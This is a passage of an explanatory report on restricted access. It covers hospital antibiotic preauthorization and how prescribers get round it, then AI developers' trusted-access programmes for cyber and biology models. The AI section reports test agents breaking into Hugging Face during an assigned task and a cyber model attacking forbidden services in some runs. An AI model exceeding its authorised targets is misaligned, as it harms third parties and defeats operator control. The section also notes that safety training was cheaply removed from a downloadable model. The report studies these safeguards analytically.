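Weekly orders for the two drugs had been almost flat and began to climb afterwards, but the change in trend was no longer statistically significant when Yarrington and colleagues left out one unusual week. The share of orders placed overnight grew from about 13% to 17%. With an average of 28 new starts a week, that is roughly one more overnight start a week. Some of these patients may have needed the drug and would previously have waited until morning, but the figures don't distinguish them from patients who did not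 need it. In return for that small increase, the hospital's specialists no longer had to approve every order through the night.

### What American accreditation requires

Since January 2023 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has required every stewardship programme to have a strategy for improving prescriptions. Its *Antibiotic Stewardship* explains that a hospital may either require approval for specific antibiotics or review prescriptions and give feedback, including on the treatment of patients with bacteria in the blood. A hospital could therefore meet this requirement without requiring preauthorization for any antibiotic. If it chooses review, a member of the stewardship team has to do it.

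The exact wording may have changed since then. Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes new rules, effective January 2026, that reduce the number of standards from 1,551 to 774. The Joint Commission (2025) also moved most of the requirements that go beyond federal regulation into a new chapter of national goals.

### Choosing a method for each drug

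Preauthorization suits a drug whose first dose can do serious harm or use up a scarce supply. It also suits most last-resort antibiotics. Doctors usually turn to these after tests have shown that other drugs will fail, so there is often time to phone for approval. The hospital must have someone qualified to take that call at any hour, and the hospitals in North Carolina did not have that coverage.

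Allowing the first dose without approval is better when the infection could become dangerous within hours and one dose does little damage. A single dose of meropenem adds much less pressure towards resistance than a ten-day course, and a patient with sepsis may not be able to wait. The rule works only if someone reviews the order before the supply allowed without approval runs out and the pharmacy has the next dose ready.

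Review afterwards works better than prior approval for common antibiotics, where the right treatment depends on results that arrive later. A hospital with few staff can review only the patients most likely to benefit. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* suggests those in intensive care, on several antibiotics or on long courses, and reports that community hospitals have reduced antibiotic use with three reviews a week. The reviews have to continue, though. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* describes a university hospital where specialists discussed carbapenem prescriptions with doctors at the bedside for six months. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month but later jumped by 14.9%.

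Jenkins and Tamma (2021), in *Thinking Beyond the "Core" Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, object that both methods make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing when the prescriber should be. A doctor who expects someone else to catch mistakes may take less care. Even so, drugs that can harm patients other than the one taking them still need a check.

Many hospitals use both methods. In the survey by Manice and colleagues, 32 children's programmes relied mainly on audit, but the totals imply that about 20 of them also required approval for some drugs. Anderson and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 15 community hospitals in which antibiotic use fell most in hospitals that had both audit and strict approval overseen by specialists. The Johns Hopkins results suggest that the two might work well on the same prescription because approval could improve the first choice and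 a review on the third day could catch treatment the patient no longer needs.

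## How prescribers get round restrictions

Preauthorization works only if doctors ask for approval when required and describe the patient correctly. Some wait until nobody is on duty to approve requests, or record a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. Others forget to renew an approval. A workaround is any way of obtaining a restricted drug without actually meeting its conditions, even if the paperwork looks complete. Displacement, in which a doctor switches to an unrestricted drug, is a separate problem because the doctor has obeyed the rule.

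### Which condition fails, and why

Each condition depends on a particular fact, such as the time of day or the patient's diagnosis. Staff can get round the condition by changing that fact, misreporting it or skipping the check.

| Condition | How staff get round it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval during set hours | Order after the approval desk closes | Evasion, if the doctor waited on purpose |
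| Approval based on the patient's details | Give the approver wrong details | Usually unclear |
| A listed indication | Record a condition the patient does not have | Evasion |
| A documented infection | Record a doubtful infection as a definite one | Pressure to justify treatment |
| Approval for a limited time | Continue the drug after approval expires | Often a lapse |
| A pharmacist's check before the first dose | Give the drug first and send the form later, or use an emergency override | Habit, delay or a real emergency |

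Evasion means breaking the rule on purpose. A doctor who intends to comply can still make an error, such as quoting an old laboratory result, or have a lapse, such as not noticing that an approval has expired. Hospital records usually show which condition wasn't met but not why. The reason matters because a reminder helps a doctor who forgot but not one who is lying.

### Waiting for the approval desk to close

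Between 8am and 10pm, doctors at one academic hospital had to page a specialist for approval to order restricted antibiotics. Overnight they could order them without approval, but they needed it the next day to continue, according to *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency for health care research. In *Evaluation of antimicrobial therapy orders circumventing an antimicrobial stewardship program*, LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007) investigated whether doctors were delaying orders until they no longer needed approval, a practice they called "stealth dosing".

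Between 10pm and 11pm, restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders, against 49.9% at other times. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50. Out of every 100 orders in that hour, 43 were for unrestricted drugs and 57 for restricted ones. At the usual ratio, 43 unrestricted orders would accompany only about 43 restricted orders. If the extra 14 were stealth doses, which doctors had held back from earlier in the evening, they made up about a quarter of that hour's restricted orders.

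LaRosa and colleagues also compared how many restricted courses continued the next day.

| Order placed | Surgical patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 9pm to 10pm (approval needed) | 98.1% continued | 84.2% continued |
| 10pm to 11pm (no approval needed) | 60.0% continued | 70.8% continued |

They inferred from this that the later orders were more often unnecessary or against guidelines. That is probably right, but it is weak evidence that doctors were waiting on purpose. A specialist had already approved the 9pm orders and had little reason to stop them in the morning, while nobody had screened the 10pm orders. The later group would therefore contain more poor prescriptions even if no doctor had delayed an order to avoid review. The rise in restricted orders just after closing time is better evidence of waiting, although another event around 10pm, such as a shift change, might contribute.

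Most of the 10pm courses continued, so many of these doctors probably had a good case for the drug and wanted to avoid the call. If so, their patients got the right drug later than necessary.

Other hospitals have had less trouble with such windows. Overnight orders rose only slightly after Duke's exemption, and Barnes-Jewish found no sign that teams were abusing its provisional orders.

### What callers tell the approver

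An approver on the telephone relies heavily on what the caller says about the patient. *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2006) checked callers' statements against medical records. In 39% of calls, at least one type of information, such as the patient's current antibiotics, contained a clinically important inaccuracy. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 48%.

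The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high when the caller came from a surgical team, and about twice as high when an infectious disease fellow took the call instead of a pharmacist.

The 39% figure counts mismatches with the record, not lies. A busy junior doctor can cause a mismatch by misremembering a test or passing on what a colleague said, and the record itself may be out of date. The difference between fellows and pharmacists also suggests that much of the problem lies in how the two people conduct the call, since a caller who meant to deceive would presumably try it with either. Pharmacists may ask more specific questions, for example.

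The direction of the inaccuracies would be a better guide to intent. A doctor who lies to get a drug will make the patient sound sicker or the bacteria more resistant, but honest mistakes should weaken the case for the drug about as often as they strengthen it.

Inaccurate information seems to lead to inappropriate advice, whatever the caller's motive. In a companion study, *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2007), an expert panel used case summaries drawn from the medical records to judge the approvers' recommendations in 200 calls. In the 163 calls where the panel agreed on whether the advice was inappropriate, the odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high when the caller had given inaccurate information.

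Linkin and colleagues examined each type of information separately and found a clear link with bad advice only for errors about microbiology, such as which bacteria the laboratory had identified. With these errors, the odds of bad advice were 7.5 times as high. The panel's most common objection was that the patient did not need an antibiotic at all. So an approver who checks the laboratory results before answering could probably prevent many of the worst decisions without judging whether the caller is honest.

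*Attitudes of Housestaff towards a Prior Authorization Based Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Seemungal and Bruno, 2011) provides the most direct evidence that some prescribers are willing to lie. In this survey of trainee doctors at a 496-bed teaching hospital, one in ten of the 116 respondents said they would make up clinical information to get the antibiotic they wanted if they thought approval was unlikely. The share was 29% among doctors who did not think the prior-approval programme was a good idea and 6% among the rest.

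The question was about what doctors would do, so the survey can't show how often they had lied. Only 41% of the trainees answered, and some of them may have been reluctant to admit that they would lie. But doctors seldom face the situation in the question if their hospital approves most requests, as Ohio State's did.

### Indications and diagnoses that fit the rule

In 2003 the Oklahoma City Veterans Affairs Medical Center began restricting expensive drugs, mainly for outpatients, to listed indications. The first 15 included the blood pressure drug losartan and the erectile dysfunction drug sildenafil, but no antibiotics. A doctor who wanted to prescribe a restricted drug had to justify it in the electronic record, and a pharmacist reviewed the request.

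Prescribers told interviewers that it was quite easy to falsify the record, because a doctor needed only to write that the patient had a condition on the list. Nobody counted how many doctors did this. A false entry can also do harm after the pharmacy has supplied the drug, because the next doctor may believe it.

The system nonetheless saved the pharmacy an estimated $1.23 million to $1.54 million a year, or 4% to 5% of its outpatient budget. The lower estimate assumes that without the rule, the share of patients on each drug would have stayed constant, and the higher assumes it would have followed the trend at other veterans' hospitals in the region. Both allow for $160,000 a year in pharmacy staff time, but neither includes prescribers' time or any extra care for patients who did worse on the cheaper drug.

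A restriction can reduce spending even when doctors could easily cheat. Many doctors may have been honest, or may have found the cheaper drug good enough once the restricted one required an explanation. Prescribers estimated that ordering a restricted drug took five to eight minutes longer.

Prescribers were not happy with the system. Of 122 prescribers, 92 answered a survey, and they rated its effect on patient care 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5.5 meant no effect. The seven who used it more than three times a day rated it 3.28. In interviews, most accepted it as a "necessary nuisance" for a hospital with a fixed budget, but some disagreed with the criteria. Pharmacists complained that they felt like the police and that doctors blamed them for refusals.

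Doctors at the University of Virginia's hospital changed what they recorded without necessarily lying. In May 1998 the hospital's rate of hospital-acquired infections rose by 30%, from 11 to 14.3 per 1,000 patient days, and stayed high. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) describes an extensive investigation that found no real outbreak. The increase had begun in the same month and the same adult wards as a new antibiotic control programme. It affected all four major sites of infection in the body, and antibiotic use did not change significantly until months later.

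The programme required doctors to document an infection to justify an antibiotic. Calfee explained in Hospital Infection Control's *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (2000) that a doctor might previously have treated a patient with a fever and some worrying symptoms without writing down a diagnosis. Under the programme, the same doctor would instead record pneumonia. Reported infections with no laboratory-identified pathogen roughly doubled, which fits this explanation well.

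The new diagnoses account for only part of the 30% increase in the rate. Calfee attributed about half of the increase to a drop in patient days, as the hospital was admitting fewer patients and sending them home sooner. The average number of infections rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 a month.

Many of the new diagnoses may have been correct. But the rule gave doctors a reason to diagnose an infection when they were unsure, and it distorted figures that the hospital used to detect real outbreaks. The hospital kept both the rule and its way of counting infections because the programme was reducing costs and, in Calfee's view, the pressure towards resistance. Staff who read the figures at least knew that some diagnoses were doubtful.

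### Approvals that nobody recorded or renewed

Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital has required approval for restricted antimicrobials since 2000. The pharmacy is supposed to dispense them only after the stewardship team or an infectious disease specialist has formally approved the dose and duration. *Stealth Stewardship* (Kim, Greenfield and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 orders from August to October 2022 and found no documented approval for 43 of them (24%).

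| Orders without documented approval | Number |
|---|---|
| Patient was under the infectious disease service | 20 |
| Drug continued past the approved period | 16 |
| Preventive antifungal approved during an earlier admission | 5 |
| Drug the patient already took at home | 2 |

Nearly half of the 43 orders were for patients of the specialists who grant approval. In many of these cases a specialist had probably agreed to the drug, or even recommended it, but not recorded a formal approval. That leaves the pharmacist unable to tell from the record whether anyone has set a dose and an end date.

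The 16 courses that ran past their approved period, about 9% of all orders in the review, are more worrying because patients were getting doses that the approval no longer covered. Kim and colleagues suspect that high staff turnover, frequent handovers and too little repeated training were to blame. The researchers excluded orders placed overnight, when the hospital lifts its restrictions, so their figures don't show whether doctors also waited for those hours to place orders.

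Staff can also give a restricted drug before requesting approval. At Thong Nhat Hospital in Vietnam, a clinical pharmacist must assess an online form before a patient receives a restricted antibiotic. In an emergency or outside working hours, the head of the department can release the drug, and the pharmacist assesses the form on the next working day. *Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems at A National Hospital* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 473 forms for 348 patients. Staff broke the procedure on 96 forms (20%). They sent 58 after the patient had received the drug, in cases that the exception did not cover, and never sent the other 38 online.

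The true rate of non-compliance may have been higher, because Pham and colleagues included only patients with at least one carbapenem form and would have missed anyone who received the drug without one.

Even when doctors submitted the form, they often didn't take the pharmacists' advice. They accepted 69 of the 129 proposed changes (53%), including 64 of the 108 dose changes but only two of the 14 proposals to use a different antibiotic. Under the procedure, the doctor and pharmacist are supposed to discuss any disagreement before the pharmacist signs, so the pharmacists apparently gave way in many cases.

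A complete record can also be false. *An exploration of workarounds and their perceived impact on antibiotic stewardship*, a study of a hospital in Malawi, cites research at five American hospitals where nurses scan a barcode before giving a drug. Problems with the technology led staff to skip steps or do them out of order. In one example, a nurse with only half a dose available scanned it twice, so the record showed a full dose.

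### The emergency override

Many hospitals keep drugs on the wards in locked electronic cabinets. A pharmacist normally reviews the order before a nurse can take the drug out, but an override lets the nurse skip that review when waiting could harm the patient.

On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center ordered Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. The pharmacy verified the order at 2:49pm, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report. Ten minutes later a nurse used the override and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses muscles. The patient received it and died the next day.

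The nurse typed "VE" into the cabinet's search, not realising that she needed the generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not come up, she used the override, which unlocked many more drugs. She typed "VE" again and vecuronium came up, according to court documents cited in KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. A case summary from the University of Florida (2022) adds that the order had not appeared when she entered the patient's name, and that Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified to technical problems with the cabinets.

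The nurse chose to use the override, but she took vecuronium by mistake while looking for a drug that a doctor had ordered and the pharmacy had already checked. She was not trying to evade the restriction on vecuronium. The override was meant to speed up access in emergencies, but it also removed the pharmacist's check on one of the most dangerous drugs in the cabinet.

Overrides seem to have been routine at Vanderbilt. The nurse told the state nursing board that staff used them every day, even for bags of fluid, and a former colleague testified that all of the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017. Vanderbilt neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread. But *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that various nurses had used overrides to get almost two dozen medications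 for the same patient in the days before her death.

In March 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of gross neglect and criminally negligent homicide, but not of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. ISMP objected to any prosecution, arguing that recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, whereas staff who break a rule often don't see the risk or believe it is justified. ISMP's account of what the nurse was thinking is partly guesswork, but the earlier overrides make it plausible that this one felt routine.

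Vanderbilt later removed vecuronium from the drugs available by override. In 2020 at least one cabinet manufacturer let hospitals require five letters in an override search instead of two. Many hospitals now keep paralysing drugs in secure kits and scan barcodes in radiology, which Vanderbilt had not done in 2017. Nurses can still override the cabinet in an emergency, but they are less likely to take out a paralysing drug by accident. ISMP had published recommendations on storing these drugs in 2016 and had already received reports of the same "VE" mistake elsewhere.

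### Why prescribers do it

In Seemungal and Bruno's survey, 60% of trainees thought the approval programme was a good idea, and 76% said they got a timely response when they paged for approval. Even so, 50% found the call frustrating and 56% believed it significantly delayed patients' antibiotics. Only a third found the process educational. Residents, who are further along in their training than interns, were more likely to feel the programme limited their autonomy (64% compared with 29%).

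At a large children's hospital that relied mainly on preauthorization, prescribers were more positive. Szymczak, Kitt and colleagues (2019), in *Threatened efficiency not autonomy*, surveyed 394 of them and received 160 replies. Of these respondents, 92.4% agreed that the programme improved care and 73.8% that it took their judgement seriously, but 68.7% said they occasionally used workarounds. Even if everyone who didn't agree that the programme improved care used workarounds, at least 60% of respondents must have both agreed that it did and got round it.

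This seems to conflict with Seemungal and Bruno's finding that doctors who rejected the programme were much more willing to lie. But inventing a patient's symptoms is more serious than most workarounds, so support for a programme may discourage outright lying without preventing milder evasions.

The children's doctors said they worked around the restrictions because they did not want to change a treatment that appeared to be working, because a consultant had disagreed with the stewardship team, or because they wanted to do everything possible for the patient. More training about antimicrobial resistance would do little to address these reasons.

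Their complaints about the process were more practical, and included too many phone calls, poor communication with the pharmacy, and gaps between approval and the arrival of the drug. About a quarter agreed that the programme threatened their efficiency. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman measured delays at Johns Hopkins, which suggests that the delays doctors complain about are real.

### What hospitals have tried

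Hospitals have tried several remedies, but there is little evidence that any of them reduces workarounds. In *Evaluation of programmatic changes to an antimicrobial stewardship program*, Hong, Epstein and colleagues (2012) surveyed junior doctors at an academic hospital in 2008, changed the programme in response, and surveyed them again in 2010. The share who were confused about its procedures fell from 59% to 39%, and the share who rated it good or very good as an educational experience rose from 84% to 98%. Less confusion should mean fewer lapses, but Hong and colleagues did not report how often doctors broke the rules. They received only 97 replies to 225 surveys.

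To make its criteria more acceptable, the Oklahoma hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee began asking prescribers for their views when it drafted new ones. Doctors could also appeal a refusal to the committee's chair, a clinician. These measures might dissuade doctors from falsifying an indication because a rule seems wrong to them.

A hospital can also limit how much of a restricted drug staff can get without going through the pharmacy. In *A qualitative study of hospital pharmacists and antibiotic governance*, pharmacists described wards that stocked only small amounts of restricted antibiotics. Anything beyond a 24-hour supply had to come from the pharmacy for a named patient. One pharmacist called this "our biggest bargaining chip". It works whether doctors forget the rules or evade them, because the ward's supply runs out either way. But the pharmacists also found it hard to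 intervene once a doctor had written a prescription, and a doctor can still get more of the drug by giving a false indication.

A children's hospital in Bogotá chose not to require approval, partly to avoid this kind of friction. According to *Soft skills as core competencies*, its stewardship team joins the treating doctors on daily ward rounds and tries to agree on any change in person. The doctors have no approval rule to get round, and a reviewer at the bedside is harder to mislead than one on the telephone, but the team depends entirely on persuasion.

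Hospitals that keep preauthorization often need to review prescriptions afterwards too. According to *The Antimicrobial Stewardship Approach to Combating Clostridium Difficile*, this is because doctors may not know the policy or may disregard it, and because they can usually order first doses at night without approval. The review can be small. Kim and colleagues found the gaps at Virginia Commonwealth by checking fewer than 200 orders, and most of those gaps needed better records and renewals rather than stricter rules.

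## Whether an AI capability can be granted separately

An AI developer can't grant one of a model's capabilities and withhold the rest as neatly as a hospital pharmacy can with antibiotics. The same weights, the numbers learned in training, let the model write a letter, repair a program or attack one.

Some useful and harmful tasks need the same skill. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix these flaws or use them to attack other people who run the same software. The correct answer is the same in both cases, so OpenAI can't remove the skill an attacker needs from the model without also removing the skill a defender needs.

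Developers mostly control the conditions under which people use a model. They can keep a separate version for approved users, relax the safeguards on some accounts, restrict the tools the model can reach, or limit its computing power.

### A separate version of the model

An AI model reserved for approved users usually shares most of its abilities with the public version, so restricting it is different from restricting a separate drug. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of security specialists in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to refuse less often and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Since the public model already had nearly the same skills, OpenAI was restricting access to a model that refused less, and anyone who got past the public model's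 refusals would have had most of what the approved users had.

OpenAI also trained its later cyber models for extra skill, with uneven results. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. The cyber version was better at turning known flaws into working attacks (exploits), but Sol did better on a harder test of the same kind. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the cyber version wrote shorter reports.

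The gap between specialized and general models may also be small for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI says the model beats the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

A capability is easier to grant separately when the model is narrow. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a model trained on the genomes of one virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model designs variants that can evade a patient's existing immunity, and it is unlikely to work for other viruses. Withholding this model withholds little beyond that capability. Carter and Butchello treat generality as a reason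 to put a tool in a higher risk category, so the models that most need restricting are often the ones whose capabilities are hardest to separate.

### Relaxed safeguards for approved accounts

A developer can also serve the same model to everyone but remove some safeguards for approved accounts. OpenAI uses two layers of safeguards, screening requests with software outside the model and training the model itself to refuse. In August 2026 OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced cyber requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits into one attack.

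| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved account without the outside screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Turning off the screening made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused nearly all of them. The large differences came from training a different version. The 2.0% figure understates the value of the approved account, though, because OpenAI intends it for less aggressive work, such as analysing malware, which the test didn't include.

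OpenAI's announcement in May shows how the access levels divide a single job. A user asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. GPT-5.5 refused under an ordinary account and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. Under an approved account, it wrote the exploit. The user then asked for an attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused this even under the approved account, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack.

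A user with an approved account who already has a working exploit can run it by hand, so the refusal protects a victim only if the attacker lacks the skill or patience to do that. The larger safeguard is the decision whether to approve the account, along with whatever OpenAI can see afterwards.

OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access to its more permissive models where it can't see much about how they are used. This could affect customers whose requests it does not keep and customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the request is for.

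### Tools and networks

Restricting tools limits what a model can do directly, but not what it can tell the user. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. Customers can also define which systems the agent may touch. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from a network OpenAI has approved, which makes a stolen password less useful. These controls don't stop the model from writing attack code that a user then copies to another machine.

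These limits must also hold when the model itself might break them. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets. It tested this by giving the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were easy to break into. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

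That is a large improvement, but 0.07% is still about seven violations in 10,000 runs without the instructions. The test was designed to provoke violations, so ordinary work might produce fewer. Blocking the connection at the network works regardless of how effective the training was, so customers who can afford both protections should have them.

The strictest version of this method gives the customer no access to the model. In one form of OpenAI's partner programme, trained staff at security firms operate the model, and their clients receive only the results. A client can learn where its systems are weak without gaining the means to attack anyone else's. The firms' staff still have the full capability, so the developer has fewer people to vet but depends more on each of them.

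### Computing power and the number of agents

A model can be much more capable when it has more computing power. In April 2026 OpenAI observed that third-party software was getting stronger cyber performance from existing models by giving them more of it. A developer could therefore give ordinary users a small computing allowance and approved users a large one, or cap how many agents a user may run at once.

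It is hard to know where to set the cap. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent tries to build a full exploit for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, normally within 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.6-Cyber under that limit, but the gap narrowed at 600 turns. A cap based on tests of one model may therefore be too loose or too tight for another.

A cap also restricts long harmless tasks, and a user can avoid it by splitting the work between sessions or accounts. The controls OpenAI lists for its cyber programme do not include a cap. Carter and Butchello suggest treating heavy use as a reason to check the user again, which seems more practical. A legitimate researcher with a large project would have to explain it but could continue.

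Cost can limit access even to a published tool. A developer can release a model's code and training data but withhold the weights, so anyone who wants the finished model has to pay to train it. This would not stop a government, but Carter and Butchello think it can work when training is expensive enough.

Apart from that last case, every method here requires the developer to keep the model on computers it controls. Toh and Jain point out that a host can monitor use, limit it and withdraw access, but can do none of this with a copy someone has downloaded. They cite a research team that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model, for less than $200 of computing.

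### OpenAI's cyber programme

A trusted access programme gives vetted outside users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI launched its cyber programme in February 2026, with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. Software monitored use for suspicious activity. All users still had to follow rules against stealing data, spreading malware and testing systems without authorization.

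On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers, which gave more access to users who proved more about themselves. The highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, but first offered the new model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It was not yet offering the model to US government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

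In August OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models without the outside screening, for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red gives them the specialised cyber models, for work that includes simulated attacks. Individuals and organisations can apply to either. Applicants verify their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept limits on use, and OpenAI monitors them afterwards. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

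The most recent changes came on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers. OpenAI said the rest of Red would get access over the coming weeks, and it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in that tier. It rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown.

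An identity check can establish that an applicant is a real security researcher, but not that the server they test next month belongs to a client. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission. Its approved networks help a little because they show where a request comes from, but the target may be anywhere.

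### Programmes for biology

OpenAI also runs a programme for biologists, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, with terms closer to a restricted drug's listed indications. It is open to organisations, which must show who they are and that the research fits their mission. They may use the programme only for the activities in their approved application. The possible activities range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, so most of the restriction comes from what each applicant has declared. The programme covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model.

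The customer does much of the monitoring. The terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue insiders and a named person who oversees the access. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary. A customer that reports its own staff therefore risks losing the service. The manufacturers who policed fast-acting fentanyl had a similar conflict of interest.

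The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework is a proposal for developers of specialised biological tools, many of whom are academics. Carter and Butchello published it in January 2026 after interviews and a workshop with experts. It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets access conditions based on the risk level and how the user gets the tool.

| Risk level | To download the full model | To use a hosted version |
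|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Open to all | Open to all |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate user | Open to all |
| 3, medium | Also a reason for access | Identified, legitimate user |
| 4, high | Also a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, legitimate user with a reason for access |

Level 1 might include a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact. Level 4 might include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data. From level 2 upwards, hosting a tool lets a developer apply the check for the level below, because the host can watch how people use the tool and flag, for example, an unusual number of queries or a request for a design related to a dangerous pathogen.

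The checks become more personal as the risk rises. An institutional email address may be enough to identify a user. If the user must also give a reason, the developer might ask for government identification and look for scientific publications. Verifying a specific project requires documents such as a grant, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are milder than those of companies that sell synthetic DNA, which often want a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a high-risk order.

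The framework's main weakness is how it assigns levels. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to evaluate how useful a biological tool would be for misuse, and many developers have no access to experts who could judge this. They offer lists of misuse scenarios and risk factors, which leave much to the developer's judgement.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

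Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began by withholding an entire model. On 7 April 2026 it gave a preview of Claude Mythos to a group of large technology and security firms under the name Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. A restriction of this kind gives outsiders very little access to the model's capabilities, as long as nobody steals the model or shares an account. But it also kept people outside the group from using Mythos for harmless work.

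Project Glasswing started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations from fields such as power, water and health care. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and the declared purpose was cyber defence. It is harder to establish what Anthropic monitors once a partner has access.

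Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and that it did not yet have them and knew of no other developer that did. This is an argument for withholding the whole model, because a developer that can't reliably block one capability can't safely release the others.

Riley reports that by October Anthropic had rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers of access and merged Glasswing into it. Google took a similar approach in September, giving its Gemini 4 Argon model first to vetted defenders, who can use it without its cyber safeguards under the Fairwind Program.

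### Missing figures on refusals and misuse

In its announcements of February, April, May and August 2026, OpenAI did not disclose how many people applied to its cyber programme, how many it refused, or how many approved users it caught misusing a model. The "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams in the April announcement were planned numbers. For Glasswing, the best-known figures are about 200 partners and more than 10,000 serious flaws found (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). These figures show that the access was useful, but not whether anyone abused it.

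OpenAI's completion rates don't supply the missing data, because they measure how a model responds to a test, not how approved people behave. Ohio State's stewardship team, by contrast, published both its approval rate and the share of requests that met its criteria. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether a programme rejects most applicants or almost none, or whether its criteria affect who is approved.

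### Two proposals for tiers

Differential access, a strategy from 2025, aims to give people who defend computer systems an advantage over those who attack them. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, possibly by publishing the model. They would manage access to riskier ones with identity checks and controls on particular functions. They would deny access to the most dangerous ones by default and admit only a few defenders. A developer would choose among these approaches by weighing its own goals, the model's capabilities, and how important and competent each group of defenders is.

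Toh and Jain would instead sort all kinds of AI systems by purpose. The learning tier would hold deliberately limited models that anyone could download. The exploration tier would cover research and development, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. The frontier tier would hold the most capable systems, which vetted organisations could use for approved purposes but nobody could download.

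Toh and Jain assign a tier by examining a system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The whole system gets the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer could not, for example, get a highly autonomous model into the learning tier by calling it educational.

This rule is hard to evade, but it fits general models badly. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's most capable model at release, so the rule would probably place it in the frontier tier. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet would then need to belong to a vetted organisation. OpenAI instead offered GPT-5.5 to everyone with strong safeguards and to approved defenders with weaker ones. Differential access can describe that arrangement because it allows different conditions for different users of the same model.

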